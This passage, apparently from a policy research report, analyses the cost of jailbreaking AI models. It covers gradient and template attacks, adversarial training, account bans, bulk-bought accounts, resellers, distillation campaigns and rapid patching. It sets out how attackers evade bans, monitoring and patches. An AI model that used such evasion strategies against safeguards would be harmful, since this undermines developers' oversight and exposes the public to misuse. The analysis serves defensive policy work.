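A larger Qwen model hindered the gradient attack, which was already expensive, much more than the template attack. From the smallest model to the largest, the cost of the gradient attack rose 20-fold, while the cost of the template attack rose 2.8-fold. With ten queries allowed, the gradient attack's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, and the template attack's fell from 99% to 94%.

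Neither ratio measures resistance alone. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the compute needed for a gradient step grows almost in proportion, so most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a bigger model. The 2.8-fold figure understates how much the compute used to query the target varied, because the total includes a judge that was the same size in every test. Ten answers from the smallest model use at most about 3 teraFLOPs, so most of the 8 in the table must come from the judge.

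The Tulu results bear more directly on whether attacks get cheaper over time, because the model stayed the same size. Training on example answers made it much harder to jailbreak, but the next two stages partly undid this. Over those two stages, the cost of the template attack halved, and its success rate within ten queries rose from 50% to 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later stages rewarded the model for things other than careful refusals. A developer trying to make its model more useful may therefore also make it cheaper to attack, and would have to repeat its safety tests after each stage to notice.

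Even training aimed at safety had mixed effects. A version of the open model Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took 43% more compute to break with the rewriting attack and 16% more with templates. But the gradient attack, which never reached 50% risk on the ordinary version, reached it on this one at 189 teraFLOPs. The researchers think this is because the extra training used attacks written in natural language, whereas gradient attacks often produce odd strings of text. The compute needed for a template attack on the version with extra training also differed about fivefold between requests for help with cybercrime and requests for harassment. Harassment was one of the categories where safety training helped most.

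An attacker who can't see a model's weights might run the gradient attack on a small open model and send the resulting text to the real target. When the researchers tried this with the smallest Qwen model and a newer model of 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on only 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further computation on a model other than the target apparently helps little.

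All of these attacks are cheap. A gradient attack on 200 requests took roughly 3 to 10 hours on one chip, and a template or rewriting attack took half an hour to an hour. If the chip costs $1 an hour, the gradient attack costs at most 5 cents per request and the others at most half a cent. At these prices, even a 20-fold difference in computation matters little to an attacker.

It might mean more on a large hosted model, but these tests can't show whether it does. No target had more than 8 billion parameters or any outer classifiers, and the attacks did not adapt to particular defences. An automated judge also decided what counted as success, and Biroli's results show how wrong such a judge can be. The method would still work for stronger systems, and it would give more information than a single success rate about models like Claude Fable 5, for which FAR.AI could give only a minimum cost.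 On the Tulu model after its first stage, for example, neither the gradient nor the rewriting attack reached 50% risk, but the rewriting attack gained about seven times as much success per FLOP.

### When both sides add computing

Developers can use more computing power too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) measured how much attackers and developers each gain from it. The study used two families of open models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests used models trained as classifiers, for example to recognise spam or to pick the less harmful of two conversations. An attack on a classifier succeeded if it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so measuring success did not require judging whether an answer was harmful enough.

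The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked the model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size.

Attackers also got steady returns. If *ρ* is the chance that an attack succeeds and *κ* is the computation spent on it, the results roughly followed

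log₁₀(*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)) = *a* × log₁₀(*κ*) + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model and task. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, and *a* is what the attacker gains from more computation. If *a* is 1, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 9%. If *a* is 0.5, the same increase raises it only to about 3%.

Without adversarial training, a bigger model reduced the attacker's gain on some tasks but not others. Howe and colleagues estimated how *a* changed with each tenfold increase in model size under a gradient attack. It fell by 0.42 for judging whether a film review was positive, but by only 0.08 for detecting spam, and it rose by 0.07 for comparing the lengths of two words. If *a* starts at 1, a fall of 0.42 means that ten times the computation multiplies the attacker's odds by 3.8 instead of 10.

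To compare the two sides, the researchers asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. Their results fit a relationship of the form

*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

where *A* is the attacker's computation, *D* is the defender's, and *k* and *s* are constants. If *s* were 1, both sides could double their spending and the success rate would stay the same. It was below 1 for every model size they studied, so attackers gained when both sides doubled.

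If *s* were 0.8, an invented value, a defender that doubled its spending would force the attacker to spend only 1.74 times as much as before. The defender's disadvantage is modest after one doubling but grows with each further one, so making attacks ten times as expensive would take about 18 times the defender's original spending.

This comparison covers growth rates but not how often each side has to use the computation. *A* is the computation used to attack one input, whereas *D* is used once and protects the model against every attacker. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training computation succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender's one-time computation was ten times what the attacker uses on each input.

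Bigger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, although each round took more computation. As models grew, attackers needed more computation relative to what the defender had used. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it.

At an earlier stage of the work, the result was different. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, reported that doubling adversarial training doubled the attacker's cost, which would put *s* at about 1, but that defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack. Gleave described the balance as strongly in the attackers' favour and saw little change with model size, because bigger models were harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting. The answer evidently depends on details of the measurement, so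 it would be unwise to extend either result to models hundreds of times larger.

Adversarial training also helped less when the attack changed. After training on attacks that add text at the end of an input, bigger models also resisted text inserted shortly before the end, but no model of any size reliably resisted text at the beginning. An attacker who thinks of a new kind of attack can therefore avoid much of the cost that the defender's spending was meant to impose.

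These experiments are limited evidence about hosted models, because the main attack needs the target's weights, which an outsider doesn't have, and the only defence was adversarial training. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red suggests that the same approach can work on a much larger model, at least against prompt injection. A company like OpenAI can afford to spend far more on defence than most attackers spend on attack, so it may be able to tolerate a value of *s* somewhat below 1.

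### Cheaper AI and the attacker's bill

The attackers' case assumes that attacks get cheaper as AI does. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price, one measure of the cost of AI, fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents.

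The rate varies widely. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The fall is steepest, about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given score, and slows to less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. Earlier estimates differ even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which costs fell 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

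All these figures describe the price of a fixed level of capability. An attacker who wants to break the newest model has to send queries to that model, at whatever its developer charges. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 list prices to show how large the difference is. Between January 2025 and July 2026:

- the price per token of a given model fell by only about 7% a year;
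- the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year;
- the price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The third figure comes entirely from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Even that fall had stopped in the first seven months of 2026, and Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all.

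A fall of 40% a year is much slower than a 13-fold fall, or 92%, but the two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few buyers seeking the lowest price would choose. Zhu's data on completed tasks also cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

For an attacker, each measure applies to a different part of the bill. Suppose an automated search uses an attacking model to write attempts and a judge to check the answers. Its running cost is then

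*n* × (*t* + *m* + *j*)

where *n* is the number of attempts, *t* is what each one costs on the target, *m* is the cost of writing it and *j* is the cost of judging the answer. The attacker can use any model that is good enough to write attempts or judge answers, so *m* and *j* should fall at something like Epoch AI's rate. But *t* is the price of one particular model, and Zhu's figures suggest that it will hardly fall at all.

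In the invented example below, a search initially takes 1,000 attempts. Each attempt costs 5 cents to run on the target and 5 cents to write and judge. The price of a given level of capability then falls 13-fold in a year.

| Search | Attempts | Spent on the target | Spent on writing and judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| In a year, against a new model at the same price | 1,000 | $50 | $4 | $54 |
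| The same, if better safeguards double the attempts needed | 2,000 | $100 | $8 | $108 |
| In a year, against a cheap model as capable as today's target | 1,000 | $4 | $4 | $8 |

In the second row, the total falls by almost half, but it can't fall much further because the target now accounts for nearly all of it. Safeguards that double the number of attempts would cancel the saving. Only an attacker satisfied with today's level of capability gets the full benefit of falling prices, and even that attacker may not, because a cheap new model may come with its developer's latest safeguards and take more attempts to break.

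The clearest drop is in the cost of the attacking model. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Someone who owns such a card pays only for electricity, which comes to about 6 cents an hour for a card that draws 400 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The attacker can also remove the model's safety training, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

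However, such a model will usually be weaker than the newest hosted model, and so will succeed less often. The attacker saves on *m* but may need a larger *n*, and each extra attempt costs *t*. Whether this lowers the total cost depends on how expensive the target is to query. If queries to the target cost very little, as they did in UK AISI's search, a weak attacking model that needs many attempts may still be the cheapest choice.

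Falling prices also don't shorten the months of research behind an attack like UK AISI's. Labour gets cheaper only if a model can do the work, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote individual prompt injections. Inventing a new search method is harder, and price indexes can't show whether models are close to doing it.

### One budget, successive models

Total cost therefore seems to be falling for attackers who keep the same target, but it may well be rising for those who try to break each new model from the most careful developers. The evidence for a rise is thinner, since it consists mainly of a few figures for how long experts took and FAR.AI's failure to break two models.

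The two sides often cite different comparisons. Here are some invented costs of finding a universal jailbreak:

| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack of 2025 | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Best attack of 2026 | $50 | $1,500 |

Attacks on the same model have become 20 times cheaper (down a column), but the newer model is 30 times more expensive to break with the same method (across a row). For an attacker who always uses the best method against the newest model, the total cost therefore rose by half, from $1,000 in 2025 to $1,500 in 2026. It would have fallen if the 2026 model's safeguards had been slightly weaker.

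Most published results fill only one or two of these cells. 0DIN ran known attacks on successive Claude models, which is a comparison across a row. UK AISI's automated search showed that a new method could cheaply break an existing type of classifier, which is a comparison down a column. UK AISI's two biology tests come closer to measuring the total cost because its experts used the best method they had each time, but the tests cover only two models.

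A better test would give attackers a fixed budget, say $1,000 of queries and 20 expert hours, to attack each major model as it comes out. In the same month, testers would try both last year's methods and their best current ones on the old model and the new one. Testing all four combinations would separate progress by attackers from progress by defenders. Testers would record queries, dollars, hours and, where possible, FLOPs, and report the chance of success at several levels of spending, as in a risk-compute curve.

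Testers would need about 40 independent runs on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true success rate from 60% to 30%. At $100 an hour for labour, each run would cost $3,000, so testing one method on one model would cost $120,000. A leading developer could easily afford that, but might find it harder to recruit enough experts who haven't already learned from one another's attacks.

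FAR.AI's leaderboard already does part of this, since it runs the same candidates on several models and has tested some of those models' predecessors. But its budget is too small to measure progress on the strongest models, and would also have to cover ordinary accounts that the developer is free to ban. If testers are exempt from bans, as UK AISI's were, better monitoring could make attacks much more expensive without changing the measured cost.

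## Can rate limits and monitoring make attacks expensive again?

UK AISI's $330 bill for 660,000 queries didn't include the cost of accounts, because its own were exempt from bans. For anyone else, that cost could be trivial or prohibitive, depending on how the developer treats accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers.

Developers have four main controls, and each hinders attackers in a different way. A rate limit slows an attacker by capping the number of requests an account can send in a minute or a day. A ban takes away the attacker's account. An identity check, such as a request for a passport photo, lets the developer connect misuse to a named person. Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many queries or accounts, so the developer can step in while most attempts are still failing, before the attacker has learned from many failures.

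### A bill for accounts

If a developer limits each account to 1,000 queries a day, a search of 660,000 queries takes almost two years with one account but ten days with 66. A rate limit therefore does little unless accounts are hard to get.

Now suppose that the classifiers flag half of the queries, that the developer closes an account after 100 flags, and that a new account costs $5. All three numbers are assumptions. Davies and colleagues reported that their search set off many flags, but the rate of one half is invented, as is the ban threshold. The number of accounts an attack uses up is

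accounts = *q* × *f* / *b*

where *q* is the number of queries, *f* is the share of them that the classifiers flag, and *b* is the number of flags that closes an account. On these assumptions each account lasts for 200 queries, or less than five hours at the maximum rate.

| | 660,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query bill | $330 | $15 | $0.50 |
| Account-days at 1,000 queries a day | 660 | 30 | 1 |
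| Flags | 330,000 | 15,000 | 500 |
| Accounts used up | 3,300 | 150 | 5 |
| Account bill | $16,500 | $750 | $25 |

The middle column is close to another UK AISI result. Davies and colleagues also attacked a much simpler classifier, a small OpenAI model instructed to answer "block" or "allow", and their search took about 25,000 to 30,000 queries.

Accounts cost fifty times as much as queries in every column, but this only matters when the search is long. An attack that needs 1,000 queries still costs less than $26 before labour, and a skilled person might need about that many. The testers who attacked Anthropic's newest classifiers averaged 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, UK AISI's seven-hour biology jailbreak would take about 800 attempts, costing $700 in labour and about $20 in accounts.

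Bans therefore mainly affect automated search. They could remove much of the advantage an attacker gets from replacing expertise with computing, while barely changing an expert's costs.

### Why not ban sooner?

A developer could close accounts long before they reach 100 flags. If its classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless requests, and the mistakes are random, a person who sends 200 harmless requests has about a one in 13 million chance of collecting five flags. The automated search would collect five in its first ten queries. Closing accounts at five flags would raise the attacker's spending on accounts to $330,000.

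Mistaken flags fall mostly on people whose ordinary work looks like misuse. If a virologist sends 50 requests a day, the classifiers flag 5% of them, and the developer never resets the count, it grows by an average of 2.5 flags a day.

| Flags before a ban | Accounts for a 660,000-query search | Account bill | Working days before the virologist loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66,000 | $330,000 | 2 |
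| 100 | 3,300 | $16,500 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 330 | $1,650 | 400 |

The developer can make the search almost as expensive as it likes if it is willing to lose customers like the virologist. Even the strictest threshold adds only $500 to an attack that needs 1,000 queries.

Developers already ban accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

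| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The periods may not be fully comparable, because the 2026 edition lists breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported countries as grounds for a ban, whereas the 2025 editions mention only the usage policy. Many of the 11.4 million users may have been banned only for signing up from an unsupported country.

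The number of wrongful bans is also uncertain, but it was probably at least 42,000 in the first half of 2026, since Anthropic reversed that many. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million, but innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal.

How long each account lasted matters most to an attacker, and a count of bans doesn't measure that. At 63,000 bans a day, the 3,300 accounts in the example would be about 5% of one day's total.

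### What an account costs

There is some evidence on the assumed price of $5. Many platforms require new accounts to verify a phone number by text message, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, tracked their prices for a year on more than 500 platforms. The average was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*, citing the security company eSentire, put the price of stolen credentials at about $15.

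| What the attacker buys | Price of each | Price of 3,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, United Kingdom | $0.10 | $330 |
| Phone verification, United States | $0.26 | $858 |
| Phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | $16,269 |
| Stolen credentials | about $15 | about $49,500 |

At the British price, the phone checks for the whole search would cost the same as its queries. But an account costs more than its phone check, and these averages are not specific to AI companies. Cheap verification also fails often. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

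The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Governments may therefore influence this part of an attacker's costs more than AI developers do. Some developers also don't require a phone number for every type of access. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company requires one for a customer's first API key, which lets software send requests directly, but no longer for a new ChatGPT account.

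Stronger identity checks make attacks even more expensive. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Anthropic uses these checks when it sees signs of abuse, and bans accounts that fail them.

Qian, whose account draws on informal conversations and desk research, found that suppliers respond by recruiting real people in poorer countries to pass the checks. As a precedent, Qian cites a black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. At $30 per account, 3,300 accounts would cost $99,000, or 300 times the query bill, which is a serious obstacle for a small group. But the person whose face is on file is not the attacker, so the check raises the price of an attack without creating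 the risk of identification that was supposed to deter misuse.

### Accounts by the thousand

The best evidence on the supply of accounts comes from a different kind of abuse, unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One commercial reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, six times as many as the jailbreak search in the example would use up.

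In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported more campaigns, which it attributed to other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu. Anthropic made these attributions itself and competes with the companies it names, but its counts of accounts and exchanges are the most detailed any developer has released.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Accounts for 660,000 queries at that ratio |
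|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | 670 | 990 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 11,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 270 | 2,500 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 230 |

The example's assumption of 200 queries per account falls inside this range. At $5 each, the accounts would cost between about $1,200 and $59,000. But these ratios are only a rough guide to a jailbreak search. Some accounts may still have been working when Anthropic counted them, and most distillation requests look harmless individually, so they should set off far fewer flags than jailbreak attempts.

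Rate limits did not stop the largest campaign, which was run by Alibaba. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At that rate, 660,000 queries would take a little over five hours. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Bans on smaller operators have had similarly brief effects. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down accounts belonging to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

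Stolen access can also last longer than the five hours in the example. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. At 1,000 queries a day, that would allow 21,000 queries. The case shows that an account can do harm for weeks if its traffic looks acceptable, though it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic catches jailbreak searches, which produce blocked requests from the start.

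All of these operators had money or a business to protect. A lone attacker starting from scratch would find it much harder to assemble thousands of accounts, unless someone who already has them is willing to sell access.

### Recognising a search

Banning accounts one at a time leaves the attacker free to carry on with the next. A developer that recognises the whole search can do more. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker typically submits thousands of nearly identical pictures to find one that the classifier gets wrong. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a stateful detector, meaning one that remembers earlier queries. It converts each picture into a short numerical code, so that similar pictures have similar codes, and computes

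*d* = average distance from the new query to its *k* nearest earlier queries

If *d* falls below a threshold, the account is probably running a search. Other researchers later defeated such detectors by adapting their attacks.

The history is relevant because Davies and colleagues adapted their search from attacks that use only an image classifier's final verdict. But similarity between requests is a weaker sign of an attack for text than for images. A company that uses Claude to sort customer complaints may legitimately send the same instructions 50,000 times a day. A developer therefore needs to combine similarity with other evidence, such as flags or signs that one organisation controls many accounts.

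Anthropic's 2026 work on distillation shows how monitoring can expose a campaign spread across many accounts. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks ordinary by itself, but not when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic noticed that the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and it traced them to specific researchers. It also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

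A jailbreak search is much smaller than these campaigns, but it should be easier to recognise because it produces so many flags. On a service that normally gets 5,000 flags a day, completing the 660,000-query search in ten days would add 33,000 a day, raising the total more than sevenfold. Staff would notice the increase even if they didn't know which accounts belonged together. To add only 500 flags a day, the attacker would have to spread the search over 660 days. Rate limits and monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone.

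Developers can also make attacks more expensive by linking accounts. In September, Anthropic said that it now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts individually. Suppose an attacker buys accounts in batches of 200 for $1,000. If the developer bans them one by one, each batch provides 40,000 queries. If the developer recognises the batch after 10,000 queries and closes all 200 accounts, the attacker needs 66 batches to finish the search, and the cost of accounts rises fourfold to $66,000.

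A long search also gives the developer a record of the attacker's attempts, including some that worked, which it can use to improve its defences. When Anthropic reproduced UK AISI's attack, it found in a preliminary analysis that training a classifier on successful attack texts may help the classifier recognise new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may also help, even though the attack can beat each of them separately. Davies and colleagues expect measures like these to slow and complicate the search but not prevent it. A measure that doubles the number of queries adds only $330 to the query bill but, on the assumptions above, another $16,500 for accounts.

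One unauthorised developer ran a search with a similar purpose to UK AISI's but a different method. It wanted Claude's private reasoning, which is useful for training, and sent more than 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the developer used those techniques in a larger campaign. In the account-cost example, 12,000 queries would use up 60 accounts and cost $300. Defenders therefore have to recognise a search within thousands of queries, not hundreds of thousands, to stop attackers who need less information than UK AISI's program did.

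### What the developer can't see

An attacker can do part of the work on a different model, such as an open-weight one on a private computer, where no developer counts flags. The 15% success rate that Ehghaghi and colleagues got this way suggests that such attacks are less reliable. Davies and colleagues note that attacks that rely solely on transfer from another model usually do worse than attacks that query the real target.

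Attackers also move between hosted models. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of the safeguards. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The virology platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In both cases Anthropic's controls worked on the product they protected, but the traffic continued elsewhere.

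Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store their requests or Claude's answers. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want these terms. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can search the text for patterns later. The virology platform used a service with these terms to hide its content, and after the bans its customers kept reaching Claude through other companies with the same terms. A developer could keep a count of flags without keeping the text, which would be enough to enforce a ban threshold but not to compare what different accounts were asking for.

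Resellers pose a different problem, because the developer sees the reseller's account but not the individual customers using it. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If one of them is searching for a jailbreak, the other customers' messages make the search harder to detect, and banning the account cuts off all of them.

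Most people who use resellers are not trying to misuse anything. *Real Money, Fake Models (2026)* attributes the market to regional restrictions and to prices that are too high for many students and individual researchers. Okta, which sells login and identity software, has also studied the market and cites a degree of anonymity as another attraction. Qian found that Chinese developers could often buy access to Claude for about a tenth of the official price. Resellers offer such low prices by pooling free credits, splitting flat-rate subscriptions and, in some cases, using stolen payment cards.

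Cheap resale doesn't refute the $16,500 estimate. Resellers can charge a tenth of the list price, which would be $33 for UK AISI's queries with the accounts included, because most customers' requests don't get accounts banned. If a customer's requests got 3,300 accounts banned, the reseller would have to charge more or drop the customer.

Buying from a reseller also carries risks for the attacker. Qian reports that researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 resellers and found that many substituted cheaper models. What was sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored about 84%. An attacker could therefore spend weeks searching for a jailbreak on the wrong model. Resellers can also keep every prompt, which gives them material for blackmail.

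Sometimes a bystander bears the cost. In *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an Okta researcher describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for someone else's usage and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Banning a stolen account also cuts off the customer who owns it.

More monitoring also means less privacy. Anthropic's investigators saw the names of institutions, unpublished research plans and drafts of grant applications. In the distillation cases, they saw passwords and surveillance records belonging to people who thought they were using a different company's model. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases and did not claim that they meant harm. Still, a system that can find a jailbreak search among millions of conversations can also find much else, and customers have to trust the developer about what it uses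 the system to look for.

Outside researchers who test safeguards trigger the same flags as attackers and can lose their accounts for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find.

### Verified access for people with a good reason

Developers could avoid part of this dilemma through trusted access, which gives looser safeguards to scientists and security professionals who prove their identity and affiliation, and tighter ones to everyone else. If the virologist in the earlier example had verified access, the developer could make the automated search cost $330,000 by banning anonymous accounts after five flags, while losing far fewer legitimate customers.

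Anthropic now argues that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It bases this argument on two cases in which researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. The classifiers let most of the work through because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known biological weapons. The same research could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The wording of a request doesn't reliably distinguish the two, but information about the user and their institution might.

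Identity checks might not be enough, however. Many of the people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists at real institutions, and verifying their identities doesn't show what their employers will do with the results. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. They could have answered questions about their intentions honestly and still passed an interview.

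A verified account is also worth more to a thief. Kirk analysed data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies. These tokens keep a user logged in, so someone who steals one from a verified biologist gets the biologist's permissions without passing any check. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often.

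Verification also excludes people who have nobody to vouch for them. A university laboratory can vouch for its staff, but an independent security researcher or a student at a little-known college may have no one to do so. Trusted access probably makes strict controls practical for the developer, but it shifts some of the false positives from people who ask suspicious questions to people without the right credentials.

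### Counting queries to a ban

The argument about monitoring depends heavily on how many queries an account can send during a jailbreak search before the developer closes it, and outsiders don't know that number. At $5 an account, the accounts for the 660,000-query search cost $165,000 if each is closed after 20 queries, $16,500 if after 200, and $165 if after 20,000.

Developers could publish that figure, and how long each ban took, after a realistic test. Independent testers would use ordinary accounts with no exemption, and the enforcement staff would not know which accounts were theirs. Some would search automatically and others by hand, since the example suggests that bans affect the two methods very differently. The testers would also record whether replacement accounts last as long as the originals, which would show whether the developer had recognised the search or only the account.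 The test need not cost much. If 100 accounts each send 200 queries, the queries cost $10 at UK AISI's price and the accounts $500, so most of the expense would be the testers' time.

Developers may want to keep exact thresholds secret because an attacker could use them to budget an attack. They could give the details to a body such as UK AISI and publish only a median and a range for an earlier period.

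The test would also need a comparison group of biologists and security professionals doing their normal work, so testers could count how many lose access. Otherwise a developer could do well on the test by banning everyone who mentions a virus.

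## How fast defenders must patch

After a developer bans the account of someone who found a jailbreak, the same text will usually still work from a new account, or for anyone the finder shares it with, until the developer patches the model by changing its safeguards. The sooner the developer patches, the less use an attacker gets from each jailbreak, unless the attacker can get around the patch by rewording the jailbreak.

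### What developers change when they patch a model

A programmer who fixes a conventional program can often find the faulty lines and rewrite them. Nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes it answer a disguised request, so developers patch in other ways:

- They can block a pattern, by having a filter reject any text that matches a known jailbreak.
- They can retrain a classifier on examples of the jailbreak, so that it learns to recognise others of the same kind.
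- They can change the model itself, with more safety training, a small trained add-on or an adjustment to its internal activations while it runs.

Blocking a pattern is usually the quickest fix, but also the easiest to evade. Changing the model needs the most testing because it can affect every answer. An add-on is a compromise in which the developer trains a few extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), one such add-on cut the success rate of three known kinds of attack to zero. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the add-on would perform against unfamiliar attacks.

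*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers concentrate on reacting quickly to new jailbreaks. At the time, attackers were breaking some newly published defences within hours. The researchers assumed that a developer would see only a few examples of each new jailbreak, so they had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones, aimed at other harmful requests, for training. They compared five ways of using these examples on GPT-4o and two small open models. They also tested modified versions of each attack, to imitate someone who adjusts a jailbreak after a patch.

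Retraining the classifier after a single example of each attack strategy worked best. It cut the success rate of the original attacks by 99.6% and that of the modified attacks by 93.6%. If both success rates had started at 50%, they would have fallen to 0.2% and 3.2%, leaving the modified attacks 16 times as likely to succeed. Text patterns written by a language model cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective against the modified ones.

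Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. A classifier retrained only on the observed jailbreaks still let through 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% when it had 1,000 generated examples per strategy. A developer can therefore use some computing power to turn one report into a fairly broad patch.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Peng and colleagues fixed the modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker keeps changing a jailbreak until it works. They acknowledged that someone who knows how a developer patches might design attacks to evade the patches. They also thought fast patching would be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. Fast patching works better when an attacker needs many exchanges over days or weeks, because the developer may be able to intervene before the attacker finishes.

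*Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that Anthropic now uses this approach in production, and found that attackers can corrupt the examples the classifier learns from. Rather than waiting for reports, *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier continuously against a program that keeps developing new jailbreaks. The classifier caught an average of 95% of unsafe content on nine tests, more than any other classifier in the comparison. It still missed an average of one unsafe item in 20, so an attacker who can try many times may get through.

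### Rewording the jailbreak, and blocking its neighbours

Developers sometimes block the wording of a jailbreak but not the idea behind it. When FAR.AI's researchers collected techniques for the *AI Security Leaderboard*, they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate online, so they kept the idea behind each prompt and usually wrote new text around it. This was enough to produce hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

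A broader patch can catch more variants, but it also blocks more harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects using 400 cases in which an open model had given a genuinely harmful answer. For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure as the harmful request and five that reused its key words.

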